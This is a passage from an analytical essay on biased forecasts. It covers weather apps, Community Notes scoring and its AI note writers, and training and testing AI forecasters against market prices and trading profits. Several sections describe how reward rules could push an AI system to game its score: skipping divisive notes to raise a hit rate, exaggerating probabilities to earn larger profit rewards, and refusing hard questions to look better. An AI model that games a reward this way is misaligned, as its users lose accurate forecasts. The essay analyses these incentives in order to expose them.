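Forecasts of 10% and 20% were still too high. The error at 20% was smaller than the 14.5 points of 2004–06, though the older figure is for same-day forecasts, so the two aren't strictly comparable. But forecasts of 70% were too low in both regions and both seasons. A company that only wanted to avoid surprising people with rain would have little reason to publish 70% when the chance was 86%.

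The National Weather Service's one-day forecasts were also inaccurate, averaging 2 to 3 percentage points too low. The service often displays no number when the chance is low, and the researchers counted each blank as 0%, which may explain part of the error.

Recent British evidence is harder to interpret. Rhodes, in *What a rain cloud really means on weather apps*, reports a University of Reading study of BBC Weather and the Met Office, the national weather service. On average, they called rain more likely than not 17% of the time, and it rained 12% of the time. These figures don't establish a wet bias, because an honest forecaster could produce them too. For example, a perfectly calibrated forecaster that gave a 60% chance of rain on 17% of occasions and a 2% chance on the rest would see rain about 12% of the time. Detecting a bias would require comparing each forecast probability with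 how often it rained when that probability was given.

A wet bias can also arise without any wish to please an audience. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026) argues that an AI model trained on too many rainy samples will forecast too much rain. If rain occurs 10% of the time in reality but 20% of the time in the training data, the model starts from odds of rain of 1 to 4 instead of 1 to 9. In a simple case, a forecast that should be 20% then becomes 36%. Testing on similarly rainy data hides the error and favors the wetter of two models. A buyer who finds a wet bias in an AI forecast should therefore check the training data before concluding that the publisher skewed the forecast to please its audience.

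### A cautious decision doesn't need a false probability

The wet bias, usually defended as a way to keep people dry, can lead some people to carry an umbrella when they would be better off leaving it at home. Suppose a woman would pay £1 to avoid carrying an umbrella, and getting soaked would cost her £10. She should take the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 10%. If the true chance is 5.5%, leaving it at home costs her 55p on average, so a published 20% makes her waste 45p. Her neighbor is wearing a suit to an interview and would lose £50 by getting wet, so he should take an umbrella at anything above 2%. Given an honest forecast of 5.5%, he would take an umbrella and she wouldn't, which is the right decision for each of them.

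A publisher that wants to encourage caution can print its true estimate of the chance of rain and add "take an umbrella if getting wet would be a problem." It can give this advice at as low a chance of rain as it likes without changing the estimate.

Weather icons already work somewhat like this. Rhodes notes that some apps, including BBC Weather, show a rain cloud for the whole day even when the chance of rain is 50% or less. This gives visitor attractions a reason to press for less gloomy forecasts. *Should Venues Push Back on "Misleading" Weather Forecasts?* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that British attractions blame the Met Office's simple icons for losses of hundreds of thousands of pounds a year. The Met Office could answer the complaint without altering its percentages, either by changing when the cloud appears or by showing which hours are likely to be dry.

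It isn't clear that audiences reward the wet bias. In the survey reported in *That's not what my app says*, a large majority didn't consider a rain forecast wrong if they stayed dry but it rained nearby. This supports half of Silver's explanation, because it suggests that false alarms do a forecaster little harm. But in the experiments reviewed in *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014), calibrated probabilities improved people's weather decisions and increased their trust. A publisher may therefore benefit from a wet bias when rain spoils someone's plans, but lose trust over several years.

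### News and election forecasts

Economists have two main theories of why news outlets lean toward their readers' beliefs. In the first, from Mullainathan and Shleifer's *The Market for News* (2005), readers enjoy seeing their beliefs confirmed. If all readers hold the same belief, competition lowers the price of news but doesn't remove the slant. If readers disagree, outlets divide the market between them and may take more extreme positions than their readers, though someone who reads both sides can still get an accurate picture.

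In the second, from Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), readers want the truth but can't tell which outlets are good. Suppose a reader gives the bill an 80% chance of passing and thinks an outlet is equally likely to be excellent (always right) or mediocre (right 60% of the time). A report that the bill will pass should raise her probability that the outlet is excellent from 50% to 59%, and a report that it will fail should lower that probability to 31%. Her reasoning is sound, since a report that contradicts what she has good reason to believe is more likely to be a mistake, but it gives the outlet a reason to tell her what she already thinks.

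The vote changes this. If the bill fails after the outlet said it would, her probability that the outlet is excellent rises to 62.5%. If the outlet had said the bill would pass, as she expected, that probability would fall to zero. In this theory, quick and visible outcomes weaken the slant, so a public record of scored forecasts should help. It would help much less with readers who simply enjoy being agreed with, and it would do little for a forecast about 2040, because the outcome is years away.

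Both theories are about what outlets report, so applying them to published probabilities is an inference. The effects measured in *man bites dog* also concern coverage. When summer temperatures were far from normal, American television channels in Democratic-leaning markets were more likely to mention climate change than those in Republican-leaning ones. Channels that frame a heatwave differently could still give the same chance of another one tomorrow.

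Election forecasters have felt pressure from their audience. In October 2012, Nate Silver gave Barack Obama about a 75% chance of winning the presidential election. Simply Statistics' *On weather forecasts, Nate Silver, and the politicization of statistical illiteracy* (2012) recounts that *Politico* columnist Dylan Byers argued Silver would probably be embarrassed if Mitt Romney won. By November 4 the forecast was 86.3%, according to Knight Science Journalism. Silver answered that a football team leading 24–21 in the fourth quarter is in a close game but is still the favorite.

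A forecaster who feared criticism like Byers's could have called the race a toss-up. If 86.3% was the honest estimate, publishing 50% would have added 0.13 to the expected Brier score, six times as much as publishing 20% when the chance of rain is 5.5%. The 2012 dispute shows that the pressure exists, but to measure how far it moves forecasters who give in to it, we would need their private estimates as well as their published ones.

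### How Community Notes scores a note

Some systems deliberately reward agreement between rival camps. The largest is probably Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful," "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful." These ratings count as 1, 0.5 and 0. X shows a note to everyone only if its score is high enough.

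The score isn't an average. *Understanding Birdwatch*, which uses the program's original name, gives the formula that predicts the rating of note n by user u:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the overall average rating, i_u is how generous the user is, f_u is the user's viewpoint, and f_n is how strongly the note appeals to one viewpoint. The score that counts is i_n, the note's appeal after allowing for viewpoint. The program estimates all of these from the ratings, without asking anyone about politics. In practice, negative values of f_u correspond to the left and positive ones to the right.

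Suppose μ is 0.5, all users are equally generous, and viewpoints are −1 on the left and +1 on the right. Everyone on the right rates one note 1, and everyone on the left rates it 0. The formula fits these ratings exactly with f_n = 0.5 and i_n = 0. If 80 of the note's 100 raters are on the right, its average rating is 0.80, but its score is still zero. A second note averages 0.75 from each side. Its overall average is lower than the first note's, but its f_n is zero and its score is 0.25.

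If only people on the right have rated a note, you can't tell from the ratings whether its appeal is broad (i_n) or partisan (f_n). The program resolves this ambiguity by penalizing large values of both. If everyone on the right rates the note 1, i_n and f_n must add up to about 0.5, and a penalty five times as heavy on i_n would reduce i_n to only 0.08. To score well, the note needs support from people who usually disagree with its supporters.

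This defends well against organized partisans, because recruiting more raters from one camp adds little to a note's score. The program also chooses among notes without rewriting them, so it does not publish the midpoint between two camps' beliefs.

### What AI note writers earn

X has let AI systems propose Community Notes since September 2025, while people still decide which ones appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own team, describes how X rewards AI writers by letting them submit more notes. An AI writer's "hit rate" is the number of its recent notes rated helpful minus the number rated not helpful, divided by the total. The total includes notes without a verdict only if they have at least ten ratings. A writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with a hit rate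 of 20% may submit 500.

Suppose 15 of a writer's 100 notes are rated helpful, 5 are rated not helpful and 80 get no verdict. Its hit rate is 10%, because the 5 notes rated not helpful are subtracted from the 15 rated helpful. If it drops 50 of the notes without a verdict, the rate rises to 20% and its allowance grows tenfold, even though readers see the same helpful notes. The rule rewards a writer for predicting which notes both camps will accept and skipping the rest. This saves volunteers' time but also gives the writer a reason to avoid divisive subjects, even when its facts are right.

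X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, makes such predictions at several stages. One model picks posts likely to receive a helpful note, others reject weak drafts, and another deletes notes that are doing badly. One of the language models that write the drafts has had extra training on Community Notes data. Li, De and colleagues (2025) had proposed this use of raters' feedback in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. This form of preference training rewards approval from people who disagree with one another, so flattering one user's view should be rewarded less.

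The effect on coverage looks large. In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, while receiving 22% of all ratings. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones. Miller and colleagues treat the AI notes as an addition to human work, but some may have replaced it, because volunteers have less reason to write a note when an AI has already posted one. Still, the number of helpful notes per day had risen 86% since the launch, so the AI notes probably did more than replace human ones.

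Delay is harder to reduce. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), by ISD, a nonprofit that studies online disinformation, reports a median of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note. Most people see a post in its first few hours. The Community Writer now proposes the first surviving note on 60% of the posts where it competes with other writers. But a note effectively needs at least ten ratings before it can appear, and writing notes faster doesn't make the ratings arrive faster.

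The best comparison of quality comes from outside X. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Only 13% of the AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 18% of the human notes. But the AI could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and received fewer ratings (a median of 22, compared with 51), which lowers their scores.

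In individual ratings, however, neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1, and left-leaning raters scored them higher by a similar amount. Right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. When Li and Bakker kept only raters who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a higher average score than human notes, 0.21 against 0.18, but weren't significantly more likely to reach helpful status. Raters also tended to tag the AI notes as more neutral and better sourced.

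None of this measures whether the notes were accurate. A calm, well-sourced note could win more approval than an equally accurate blunt one. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 97% of sampled notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but that study covers one subject and predates the AI writers.

### True statements that divide people

The main objection to this kind of scoring is that some true statements divide people. Suppose an accurate note gets an average rating of 0.9 from the left and 0.2 from the right. Under the formula in the earlier example, it would score 0.05, barely above a purely partisan note. The score doesn't show whether the right is rejecting a false claim or an unwelcome fact. A false note could also score very well if it fits a misconception both sides share.

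ISD describes a "paradox of consensus" in which trust in the program might fall if notes appeared more often on controversial subjects. People may trust the program partly because it shows few notes on the subjects where they disagree most. A missing note therefore doesn't show that a post is accurate.

I think the filter is a defensible way to decide which notes to attach to posts, since a wrong or partisan note can do harm and a missing one leaves readers no worse off. But it would be a poor way to choose a probability.

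### An even-handed tone and an honest number

Suppose a forecasting company gives a government bill a 20% chance of passing. It could write: "The government has a majority on paper, and its whips expect some rebels to return. Enough members have promised to vote against the bill that we put its chances at 20%." The bill's supporters may dislike the number, but the description presents their case fairly.

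The company could instead put the chance at 50% and write that both sides have a strong case. This would add 0.09 to the expected Brier score, though it may sound more balanced. If raters from both camps had to approve the number itself, the reward would push it toward a compromise between their beliefs, as in the earlier case of equal annoyance.

Neutral wording can also hide a distorted forecast, because readers may take a fair tone as evidence that the number is unbiased. An editor can check the wording by asking whether each side would recognize its own argument in the text, and check the number by asking what the forecaster would have published if nobody had known which side it favored.

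## Use market prices in an AI forecaster without copying their errors

An AI forecaster can also pick up a distortion from an outside estimate, most often a market price. Developers reward models for matching prices, show them prices as information, and judge them by their profits from trading against prices. A price that is a few points off can be very useful as information but a poor standard for grading a forecast.

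### Training a model to match prices

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small open language models to match Polymarket prices. For each of the site's 512 most heavily traded yes-or-no questions, Levy gave the model a short news summary and treated the current price as the right answer. The model wrote 16 forecasts per question, and training made the ones closest to the price more likely.

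Levy measured closeness by cross-entropy. For a price q and a forecast p, this is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p equals q. Training cut the average from 1.66 to 0.42 for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training, scored 0.62 on the same questions. Models with 3 and 7 billion parameters ended up at 0.31 and 0.41, so size made little difference. Levy suspects that the news summaries limited all of them. One summary wrongly implied that a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had already failed under the market's rules, and the model answered 100% when the market price was 0.6%.

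The experiment shows that a small model can learn to reproduce market prices from a paragraph or two of news. It doesn't show that the model forecasts events better than Claude, because Levy graded these forecasts against prices rather than outcomes. If the price is 60% and the true chance is 70%, a forecast that copies the market's error gets a cross-entropy of 0.673, while the correct forecast gets a worse 0.696. Errors of this size are realistic, since Polymarket contracts in the band starting at 60 cents won about seven percentage points more often than their prices implied.

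### Why not train on outcomes?

Levy uses prices because single outcomes are noisy. Even the best possible forecast of an event with a 60% chance scores poorly four times in ten.

If the true chance is 0.60, one outcome has a variance of 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. The average of n comparable outcomes, used as an estimate of the true chance, has an expected squared error of 0.24/n. A price that is off by 2 percentage points has a squared error of 0.0004, so it takes 0.24/0.0004 = 600 outcomes to match the price's accuracy.

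| Error in the price | Squared error | Comparable outcomes needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.0001 | 2,400 |
| 2 points | 0.0004 | 600 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 96 |
| 10 points | 0.0100 | 24 |

These numbers assume that the price is off in the same direction on all the comparable questions. If each price is instead off by a random 10 points, the errors cancel as the model trains on more questions, 24 times as fast as the noise in outcomes does. An error that all the prices share doesn't cancel, so a model trained on a million prices that are each 2 points too high will make forecasts that are also 2 points too high.

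Prices are therefore a better target than outcomes only when comparable outcomes are scarce. A developer can also use both. With 600 comparable outcomes and a price that is off by 2 points, the simple average of the two estimates has half the expected squared error of either one. Deciding which questions are comparable is hard in practice, because no two elections or court cases are quite alike.

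Levy tested the effect of noise with school math problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One model trained on the correct answers. Another trained on random outcomes: if the answer was 40, the outcome was 100 with a 40% chance and 0 otherwise. A third was rewarded only for writing its answer in the right format. After 512 problems, the first model gave the exact answer about 75% of the time, the second about 65% and the third about 67.5%, so the second model had apparently learned nothing from the random outcomes. Levy also trained models on the outcomes of real questions from Manifold and Metaculus, and those models ended up answering 50% to every question.

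This evidence against training on outcomes is weaker than it looks. In a note added in October 2026, Levy cites research showing that a detail of GRPO, the training method, harms calibration, and says this weakens the thesis's outcome-based results. GRPO takes the difference between each forecast's reward and the average reward for the same question, then divides it by the standard deviation of those rewards.

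To see why the division matters, suppose the model's forecasts cluster around 60%, the reward is the Brier score, and 60% of such events happen. Without the division, each "yes" pushes the forecasts up with a strength proportional to 0.4, and each "no" pushes them down with a strength proportional to 0.6. The pushes balance, as they should. Dividing by the standard deviation makes every push equally strong, so "yes" wins because it happens more often, and the forecasts climb toward 100%. When the target is a price, every push points toward the price anyway and the division does little harm. Levy's comparison therefore put outcomes at a disadvantage. (This doesn't explain why the models settled on 50%, so something else probably went wrong too.)

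Mantic's model improved after training on the outcomes of about 10,000 questions, so the noise doesn't rule out this approach at that scale. A developer with far fewer outcomes can correct the prices for known biases before training on them. In either case, the final test should use outcomes the model hasn't seen, because a test against prices would give better scores to forecasts that share the prices' remaining bias.

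### Combining a model with the market

A price can also be an input to the forecast. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten language-model agents search the news and make separate forecasts, and a supervising agent investigates their disagreements. The system then multiplies the log-odds of the resulting forecast by √3, which turns 60% into 67% and 70% into 81%. Alur and colleagues say that language models hedge too much toward 50%, probably because of preference training. Other researchers blame the same training for overconfidence, so this correction may not suit every model.

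Alur and colleagues tested the system on 322 heavily traded markets about politics, economics and technology, at five dates each. The system's Brier score was 0.126 and the market's was 0.111. A weighted average of the two scored 0.106, better than either. The best weights were 33% for the system and 67% for the market, so a forecast of 55% and a price of 70% would combine to about 65%. The weight on the system is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 12% to 47%.

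It may seem odd to give a third of the weight to the less accurate forecaster. Let M be the model's Brier score, P the market's, and D the average squared gap between the forecast and the price. If the model gets weight w, the combined forecast scores

wM + (1 − w)P − w(1 − w)D.

The last term is the gain from disagreement. The weight that gives the lowest score is

w = ½ − (M − P)/(2D).

The reported scores imply that D was about 0.044, or a typical gap of 21 percentage points between the system and the market. The formula then gives a best weight on the system of about 33%, the same weight Alur and colleagues found. A model that is worse than the market should still get some weight as long as M − P is smaller than D. At a 33% weight, the combined forecast keeps two-thirds of any error in the price, unless the model errs in the other direction.

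The weight of one-third applies only to forecasts the agents make without seeing the price. Suppose the agents had seen the 70% price and moved halfway toward it, from 55% to 62.5%. The same weights would then give 67.5% instead of 65%, and the agents' own research would get only one-sixth of the weight. A developer should either hide the price from the model and combine the two numbers afterward, or let the model see the price and estimate new weights.

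### Putting the price in the prompt

The report also compares forecasts with and without the price in the prompt, on 76 market questions from ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters.

| What the model had | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Neither search nor price | 0.116 |
| Price, but no search | 0.103 |
| Search, but no price | 0.085 |
| Search and price | 0.075 |
| For comparison: the price itself | 0.096 |

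A model that saw the market price but couldn't search made worse forecasts than the price itself, so its users would have been better off using the price directly. When the model could search, seeing the price improved its forecasts, though 76 questions are too few to measure precisely by how much.

On the same 76 questions, the best combination gave the market a weight of only 14%, and the combined forecast was slightly worse than the system's own. The system's score in that comparison was 0.075, the score of the version that was given the market price, so its forecast probably already reflected that price. The low weight is therefore not good evidence that the market forecast poorly.

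A good score from a system that reads prices may therefore reveal little about the model. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested models that were given only the question. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 on Polymarket questions that resolved from mid-2025 onward. Always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.216, so the models did only slightly better than that. These scores aren't directly comparable with those for the 76 questions above, because the questions are different. A buyer who wants to know what a forecasting product adds should ask for its scores with and without prices, and for the score of the prices alone on the same questions.

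### When agreement becomes the goal

Agreement with market prices is a tempting measure of forecast quality because it is available immediately. Alur and colleagues compared their system's forecasts on 1,750 open markets with current prices. The average squared difference was 0.052 with search and 0.091 without it, which they took as a sign that search improved the forecasts.

This is a reasonable check for gross failure. On 64 closed markets, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. But the gap between the forecast and the price is also D in the formula for combining them. A team that kept adjusting its system to shrink this gap would end up with a slow, expensive copy of the market price.

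Starting from analysts' forecasts can make a language model agree with analysts more but predict earnings less accurately. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on forecasting companies' next-quarter earnings per share from their quarterly reports. The models either wrote a forecast directly or wrote an adjustment to the average analyst forecast. Starting from the analysts' average raised the share of forecasts that fell within the range of the analysts' own forecasts from 41.1% to 59.5%, but it also increased the average error against the earnings that companies later reported.

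The size of that increase is hard to interpret. The paper gives it as 10.8, apparently in dollars per share, although the instructions limited adjustments to $3. The analysts' average must have been far from the reported figure for some companies, and a few of these could dominate the result. The comparison with individual analysts is less sensitive to extreme cases. Models that started from the average beat the best analyst 7.4 percentage points less often, and their record against the median analyst didn't clearly change.

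Both versions of the prompt included the analysts' average, but only one required the model to build its answer on it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that seeing a consensus is harmful. If Wang and colleagues had measured only how closely the models matched the analysts, the less accurate version would have looked like an improvement.

### How a bad forecast can make money

Trading profit is a harder test than agreement with the market, because a trader earns nothing by repeating the price. But profit doesn't measure accuracy directly either. In the earlier example from Gu and colleagues, a forecaster who says 90% makes money on average by buying at 50 cents, although the true chance is 60%.

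Their betting rule explains why. For the Brier score, a forecaster with forecast p who faces a price q buys 2(p − q) contracts, or bets against the event if this is negative. If the true chance is t, each contract gains t − q on average, so the expected profit is

2(p − q)(t − q) = [(t − q)² − (t − p)²] + (p − q)².

The part in square brackets is the forecaster's lead over the market in expected Brier score. The last term is never negative and depends only on how far the forecaster disagrees with the market. The next table applies the rule to several forecasts, with the true chance still at 60% and the price at 50 cents.

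| Forecast | Contracts bought | Lead in accuracy | Disagreement | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.10 | −0.0125 | 0.0025 | −$0.01 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 0.0075 | 0.0025 | $0.01 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | $0.02 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0 | 0.0400 | $0.04 |
| 90% | 0.80 | −0.0800 | 0.1600 | $0.08 |

The forecaster who says 90% earns four times as much on average as the one who correctly says 60%, because the first bets four times as much on the same side. Everyone who buys the contract has the same expected return of 20%, because they all pay 50 cents for something worth 60. Profit on a single question therefore shows that the forecaster chose the right side of the price, but not that the forecaster's percentage was right. If a developer used this profit as a training reward, a model that knew which side was underpriced would get a larger reward by exaggerating.

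A forecaster can also lose money despite being more accurate than the market. In another example from Gu and colleagues, a market has three possible outcomes priced at 10, 89 and 1 cents, and the true chances are 5%, 10% and 85%. A forecaster who says 61%, 39% and 0% is badly wrong but still closer to the truth than the market, with a total squared error of 1.12 against 1.33. If this forecaster bets only on the first outcome, where it disagrees most with the market, it pays 10 cents for something worth 5 and loses half its stake on average. Their rule would also bet heavily against the second outcome, which costs 89 cents and is worth 10, and the combined bets would make a profit.

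Bets of equal size can also lose money across separate yes-or-no questions, even when the forecaster is more accurate than the market overall. Suppose a market prices eleven events at 50% each. The forecaster gives the first an 80% chance, which is correct, and gives each of the other ten a 52% chance when the true chance is 46%. Buying one contract on each question gains an average of 30 cents on the first and loses an average of 4 cents on each of the others, for a net loss of 10 cents. Under the betting rule, the forecaster would instead buy 0.6 contracts on the first question and 0.04 on each of the others, for an average net gain of about 16 cents.

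Gu and colleagues prove that their rule makes an expected profit whenever the forecaster beats the market's Brier score, provided that the bets don't move the price too much. They also prove that essentially no other rule has this guarantee, although other proper scoring rules have their own matching betting rules. But a buyer can't infer from a profit that the forecaster was more accurate than the market, because the disagreement term may have produced all of it.

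### Tests with AI forecasts and real money

The paper applies the rule to 94,453 forecasts on Kalshi and Polymarket questions from 18 forecasters, each a combination of model and prompt. The trades were simulated at real buying and selling prices, on the assumption that the bets wouldn't move those prices. The table splits the returns of five of these forecasters into the two parts of the formula, in percentage points of the money spent.

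| Model | From accuracy | From disagreement | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | +64.8 | −0.2% |

Five of the 18 forecasters had better Brier scores than the market, and all five made money. Five others made money despite scoring worse than the market, though among these five, only GPT-5.5's profit was clearly above zero. Ranking the 18 by profit would have put the most accurate forecasters at the top, but a modest profit didn't show whether a forecaster was more or less accurate than the market price.

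Returns depended heavily on how the trader sized the bets. With Gemini's forecasts, an equal bet on every market would have returned about 9% instead of 39%. Betting by the Kelly rule, which treats the forecast as the true probability, would have lost everything. With GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts, the Kelly rule would have returned more than 1,200%, but the margin of error is too wide for that figure to be informative.

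Gu and colleagues then had Gemini 3 trade on Kalshi with $200 for 26 days in April and May 2026. The model received each contract's rules and market data, could search the web, and updated its bets every two hours. It finished with $360.67, a gain of 80%. Without the three best and three worst trades, the gain was 24%.

Much of the profit came from a few mispriced contracts. One asked whether the US oil reserve would stand above 415 million barrels on April 1. The government had announced a large release of oil, so "yes" cost 12 cents. Gemini bought 81 contracts on the grounds that the official measurement would take place before the first deliveries could count, and sold them the next day at 87 cents for a profit of $60.75. After losses on an earlier "no" bet, this market contributed $45.65, or 28% of the pilot's total gain.

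That trade shows skill at reading rules and news. However, the strategy in the pilot can profit without the forecaster being right about events, because it adjusts the position as prices change. The next price therefore replaces the true chance t in the formula. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents, its true chance is 50%, and excited buyers are about to push the price to 65 cents. A trader who predicts this can buy now and sell later at a profit, even though the original price was right. A model trained on such profits would learn to predict how other traders will move the price.

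The pilot was also short, and it was meant to test whether the rule could work despite fees and thin markets. It made money after $26.31 in fees. One of the five authors works at Kalshi, which earns fees when people trade. This doesn't cast doubt on the algebra, but a longer trial by people with no stake in an exchange would be better evidence about the returns.

### How good are AI forecasters now?

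The best-known test comparing AI forecasters with people is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It asks only about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have seen the answers. Epoch AI explains that some questions come from prediction markets and a program generates others from databases of information such as economic statistics. The human standard is a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests.

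AI forecasters have caught up quickly with human experts. *ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of that name, found that expert forecasters beat the best language model. Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the lead had shrunk to 0.017 in Brier score and that the trend pointed to parity in November 2026. By July, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. They included models from xAI and Google DeepMind and a system from Cassi AI, which led the AI entrants. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* notes that the superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first that month.

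The comparison depends on an adjustment for difficulty, because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the newest models have answered none of those questions. The overall score also mixes two skills. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, looked at the market questions separately in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). It put the superforecasters' Brier score at about 0.039 in the spring, against 0.059 for the best AI.

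The market questions can also show directly what AI forecasters add to a price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares ForecastBench entrants with a program that repeats the market price given with each question. By August 11, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had scored worse than the price, and none had reliably beaten it after a correction for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, if all 527 were only as good as the price, about 13 would appear to beat it by chance at the usual threshold. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to reliably beating the price.

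This is compatible with the profits in Gu and colleagues' simulations, where the best AI forecasters led the market by less than 0.01 in Brier score. It takes many resolved questions to establish a lead that small. Many of the 442 are older models, so the count reflects the history of AI forecasting more than the current leaders. But it shows that matching superforecasters and improving on a market price are separate achievements, and that most systems have managed neither.

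Testing a forecaster on past events can show good results sooner, but the answers may leak into its search results. Alur and colleagues reported a slightly better Brier score than the superforecasters' on an early set of ForecastBench questions, 0.108 against 0.111, after most of the outcomes were known. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, called this the best of the parity claims it examined but said that leakage and chance remained possible explanations. Leakage probably didn't matter much. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of search results revealed something about the future, and removing every suspicious result changed the score by less than 0.001. Chance is harder to rule out because the forecaster's lead was only 0.003.

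On Metaculus, people and bots answer the same questions at the same time, so their scores can be compared without the adjustment for difficulty that ForecastBench needs. The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was small enough to be luck. Metaculus also ranks language models by running 65 bots with the same prompt and scoring them against one another. This ranking helps developers choose a model to build on, but it doesn't measure commercial products, which have their own prompts and search tools.

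Alexander reports that Preseen's AI forecasting system turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Luck is an unlikely explanation. If prices were accurate and there were no fees, a trader's average wealth would stay the same whatever the strategy, so the chance of multiplying it by 57,000, as Preseen did, would be at most 1 in 57,000. A few of a million reckless gamblers might manage that, but there are far fewer than a million AI forecasting companies.

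Under strict conditions, a gain like this can measure accuracy. If a Kelly bettor gives an event probability p and the market prices it at q, her money is multiplied by p/q if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't. The logarithm of her wealth therefore grows by exactly her lead over the market in logarithmic score. Over 1,000 successive bets, a 57,000-fold gain would require an average lead of about 0.011 per bet, roughly the lead of someone who knows that an event priced at 50% has a 57% chance. But a trader can make the same money without that lead by predicting price changes, or by buying and selling related contracts whose prices are inconsistent. Telling these explanations apart would require a record of the bets and the forecasts behind them.

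FutureSearch's founder says the company beat the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to rise or fall with the market, and did about as well on Kalshi and Polymarket. The stock returns suggest that its research finds information other investors have missed, but they are less direct evidence of accurate probabilities than the prediction-market returns, because a share never resolves to yes or no. A customer who wants to know whether events FutureSearch rates at 7% happen about 7% of the time would learn more from a few hundred resolved forecasts, each listed with the market price when the forecast was made.

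## Test a forecasting tool for drift

If a vendor doesn't publish such a record, its customers can make their own with a list of questions, several accounts and a spreadsheet. They can change the prompt, reverse the question and compare accounts within a few days. Checking calibration and comparing the tool with the crowd take months, because the outcomes have to be known first.

### Fix the questions in advance

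*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the gold standard as asking about future events, waiting for the outcomes, and then scoring the answers. The usual shortcut is to backtest on past events, but the tool may already have access to those outcomes.

Before asking the tool anything, testers should write down the questions, the rule and source that will settle each one, the exact prompt and the planned analysis. They should choose questions by a rule, such as taking every political question that a prediction market opens in a given fortnight. Forecasts drift further toward customers' views the more customers disagree with the publisher, so the list should include plenty of questions on which customers lean strongly one way.

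The test log should record every reply with its time, the account that received it and the market price at that minute. Publishing the log's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, makes it possible to prove later that nobody edited it. The log should also count refusals, because a tool that skips hard questions can look better than it is. In the Polymarket test by Li and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave usable forecasts on 1,152 recent questions, while the other models gave about 1,500. Comparisons between two tools should therefore use only questions that both answered.

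### Plot calibration and split the score

Suppose a tool made 400 forecasts and used only four percentages.

| Forecast | Questions | Events that happened | Frequency | Forecast minus frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 5 | 5% | 5 points |
| 30% | 100 | 20 | 20% | 10 points |
| 70% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 10 points |
| 90% | 100 | 85 | 85% | 5 points |

A calibration plot shows forecast probabilities on one axis and observed frequencies on the other, so accurate probabilities lie on the diagonal. Here all four points are on the same side of the diagonal, 7.5 percentage points away on average. If the forecasts were correct and the questions independent, the average gap would have a standard error of about 1.9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

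The Brier score equals miscalibration minus resolution (also called discrimination) plus uncertainty. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each row's forecast and frequency. Resolution is the average squared gap between each row's frequency and the overall frequency, here 42.5%. Uncertainty is the overall frequency times one minus that frequency, or 0.425 × 0.575. The next table compares these components in the example with those Li and colleagues report for Claude Opus.

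| | Example | Opus, events up to 2024 | Opus, events after mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0.006 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.101 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.244 | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.150 | 0.207 | 0.193 |

(Rounding explains discrepancies of 0.001.) Opus was worse at telling which of the newer events would happen, but it scored better on them because its calibration improved and the questions had less uncertainty. A vendor's Brier score can also improve because the questions got easier.

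In the example, every forecast is 5 or 10 points too high, but removing all the miscalibration would improve the score by only 0.006. The gaps in the plot are therefore more useful than the score for finding drift. With 100 questions per row, even correct forecasts would show a miscalibration of about 0.0015, because frequencies vary by chance.

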